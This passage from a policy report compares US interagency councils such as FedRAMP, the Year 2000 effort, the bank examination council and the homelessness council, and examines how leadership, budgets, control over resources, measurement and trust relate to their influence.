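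GAO's advice on the chair is less definite. It found that a single leader speeds up decisions and clarifies who is accountable, while shared leadership gives agencies more of a stake in the work. Successful councils have used both arrangements. The Year 2000 council had one leader, and the bank regulators take turns as chair. In 2024 Congress tried to combine the two approaches for the government's cross-agency priority goals, which are four-year targets that OMB sets with agencies. Each goal must now have at least two leaders, one from the president's staff and one from an agency that contributes to it.

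GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) also covers those goals and reports the views of 14 people, including former OMB staff, former goal leaders and outside specialists. One called dedicated funding "a game changer". Others said that goals on speeding up infrastructure permits made progress because they had clear leaders and sustained funding. GAO did not check these claims and warned that they could not be generalized beyond the people who made them.

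Some councils have had influence without large budgets. The bank examination council standardized reports and ratings with a tiny staff, and three of the four groups in GAO's 2014 study had no budget of their own. The fourth, the U.S. Interagency Council on Homelessness, had an appropriation of $3.3 million for 18 employees in fiscal 2012.

The difference probably exists because members do most of the work. The emergency money for Year 2000 repairs went to the agencies that had to fix their computers, and permitting reform also needed people to process permits. Money for the work therefore seems to matter more than money for the council. FedRAMP again fits this pattern worst, because it sped up on a smaller budget.

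Deadlines are only weakly associated with influence in these cases unless missing one has consequences. Many agencies kept using unauthorized cloud services for years after OMB's FedRAMP deadline, but they took the Year 2000 date seriously because no official could extend it.

### Control over something others need

A council's formal power over agencies is a weak guide to its influence. Agencies have been slow to list the systems that the national security committee's binding rules cover, while the bank regulators carried out decisions on bank reports even though they did not consider those decisions mandatory.

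In several of the cases where conduct changed, one body controlled something others wanted. Cloud companies wanted approval from FedRAMP's board. During the Year 2000 work, agencies wanted technology money that OMB could withhold. The NSA is in a similar position because of its codes and keys.

Having a lead agency goes with influence fairly well across the cases, because a lead agency usually holds this kind of control. The biotechnology committee is again the exception, since a lead agency is of limited use if the council's members can keep it from acting. EPA was the lead agency for most engineered microbes, but OMB and the committee could still hold up its rule.

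Too much independence causes the opposite problem, as when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic without consulting the supply chain council. The bank regulators fall in between. Each can enforce the common standards alone, but has little reason to ignore them because they make its own job easier.

### Measurement without a penalty

The congressional scorecard on information technology is the best test of whether publishing results works without a formal penalty. Agencies' grades rose, though better reporting may explain part of the increase. One former goal leader told GAO for its 2026 report that such scorecards reinforce accountability when they focus on meaningful outcomes. Another warned that a scorecard tracking irrelevant data only adds work.

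The homelessness council is a second test. Its members agreed to measure progress with one count, the number of people without homes on a single night in January. GAO reported that this took difficult negotiations, because agencies had to accept the same definition of homelessness and the same counting method. The housing and veterans departments then adopted matching targets for reducing the number of homeless veterans, which fell by about 24 percent from 2010 to 2013, although neither department faced a penalty for missing its target. But the departments also ran a joint program that paired rent vouchers with medical and social services, and the vouchers may have contributed more to the decline than the shared count did.

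Cross-agency priority goals had less success, although Congress required OMB to review them every quarter and publish the results. In September 2025 GAO found that the law had made goals clearer and reporting more consistent, but that its overall effectiveness was uneven. Participants in GAO's discussions said that administrations changed the measures and that responsibility for overseeing cross-agency work was spread across many congressional committees. Inspectors general were mostly not involved.

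Measuring agencies without penalizing them therefore seems to work when the measure stays the same and someone with authority asks about the results. For the scorecard, a House committee could call an agency's CIO to a public hearing. No comparable body questions agencies about the inventories of their own AI systems.

The bank examination council fits this pattern worst, because its members adopted common reports even though nobody publicly measured whether they did. They needed the data themselves, so it took no public pressure to get them to collect it. Published measurement probably matters most for standards that agencies would rather avoid.

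### What joint approval buys

Joint approval can make a decision more valuable. Agencies relied heavily on FedRAMP's board because three departments had examined each service it approved.

Freeman and Rossi describe a similar benefit from the joint rule for cars that EPA and the highway safety agency wrote. After decades of working separately, the agencies formed joint technical teams and pooled their data. The highway safety agency revised parts of its model using EPA's research, though each agency kept its own model. Carmakers got one set of requirements and had less chance to play the agencies against each other. The joint rule was also durable, because the agencies can change it only through another public process, unless Congress steps in.

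Freeman and Rossi warn that giving one agency a veto over another can lead to long negotiations and may let an interest group block the other agencies by winning over just one. The biotechnology committee's deadlock over EPA's rule is the clearest example of such delay.

Majority voting avoids a deadlock but may leave gaps, as it did when the FDIC refused to adopt the bank council's definition of capital.

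FedRAMP's board is the clearest evidence that joint approval need not be slow, because its reviews became much faster while the same three departments made the decisions. Freeman and Rossi also point out that the time spent on coordination should be weighed against the duplicate work it avoids. One slow joint review may take less work than 20 quick separate ones, but only if many agencies want the same service.

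### Trust or a superior

Much of the practical advice on interagency groups is about building trust and finding shared goals. For the 2023 report, GAO reviewed recent academic research and interviewed nine specialists and six award-winning senior executives. It arrived at eight practices:

- define common outcomes
- ensure accountability
- bridge organizational cultures
- identify and sustain leadership
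- clarify roles and responsibilities
- include relevant participants
- leverage resources and information
- develop and update written guidance and agreements

None of these features gives a council the power to overrule a member. The people GAO interviewed were mostly experienced in making voluntary cooperation work, so they may give too little weight to cases where it fails.

GAO gave an example in 2014 of how trust can settle a dispute. Officials in a southeastern environmental partnership disagreed about controlled burns, fires that land managers set deliberately to keep landscapes healthy. EPA considered the burns a source of air pollution, while the military and the Agriculture and Interior departments considered them necessary. After the two sides had met in person over time, the land managers adopted methods that reduced the environmental harm, and the pollution officials came to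 appreciate why the fires were useful.

Skeptics doubt that this works when members' interests conflict. Harold Seidman, who spent 25 years at the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor (Boutilier, *Organization Man*, 2002), called interagency committees "the crabgrass in the garden of government". *The rise and fall of interagency cooperation* (1997), a study of the government's climate research program, quotes the remark, and its abstract adds that everyone condemns these committees but new ones keep growing.

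*Demystifying the Interagency Process*, from ADST, an association that records the experience of American diplomats, explains why many disputes between departments go unresolved. Only the president can settle a disagreement between cabinet departments, and cabinet secretaries don't like to take their quarrels to the president. That account concerns foreign policy, but the FDIC's refusal over capital followed a similar course, and in that case the president could not step in.

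The two views can be reconciled because they describe different kinds of disagreement. Officials in GAO's 2014 groups also warned that agencies would not spend time on a goal that did not serve their own objectives. By law, an agency also may not spend its appropriation on work unrelated to its purposes. Trust can help members discover a shared interest, as with the controlled burns, but it can't create one.

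Freeman and Rossi take a middle position, expecting voluntary agreements to work when agencies see the need for them, have the resources and are not in serious conflict. Otherwise, they think an outside push, and perhaps a central supervisor, will be necessary. The bank regulators' record fits this well, because they agreed on reports that all of them wanted and split over capital. The biotechnology committee's record fits only in part, because it had a superior in the White House, but the White House kept changing its mind about which organisms EPA should oversee. A superior can settle a dispute, but agencies also need the decision to stay the same long enough to act on it.

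### Sharing as a result in itself

All of these comparisons count a council as influential only if someone changed what they were doing. That standard is somewhat unfair to councils whose job is to share information. An agency that studies another's failed project and correctly decides to keep its own plan has benefited, although nothing visible has changed.

Sharing information sometimes changes what agencies do, too. One of the four groups that GAO judged successful was a council of 20 federal bodies that worked to help people leaving prison. It published short papers correcting common mistakes about government rules, including the belief that former prisoners generally could not get public housing. Justice Department officials said that several local housing authorities, including those in New York City and New Orleans, then reconsidered their admission policies. The Department of Veterans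 Affairs, a council member, dropped a rule that had kept it from reaching out to imprisoned veterans until six months before their release.

Another group, which worked on rental housing, tested a single inspection that would satisfy every agency subsidizing a property. By its own count, this avoided 120 duplicate inspections in six states. Neither group could compel anyone.

These changes were modest, and the prison council had deliberately started with easy ones to build support, but critics of advisory councils tend to overlook such results. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of interagency policymaking, reports that most cooperation of this sort is voluntary and begins without any formal requirement from Congress or the president. That supports the value of sharing, but leaves open how often agencies need a standing council to do it.

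Sharing helps less with contested problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)* criticizes interagency bodies for often recommending whatever leaves agencies the most flexibility, and says they may avoid ethical questions or the concerns of the people affected. This is likely when every member has to live with the advice and nobody outside the group has a vote.

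The case for sharing also depends on agencies using what they receive, and neither the CIO Council nor the Chief AI Officers Council has left much evidence that they do. A council could easily test its value by asking members each year which templates or lessons from other agencies they had reused and what that had saved them.
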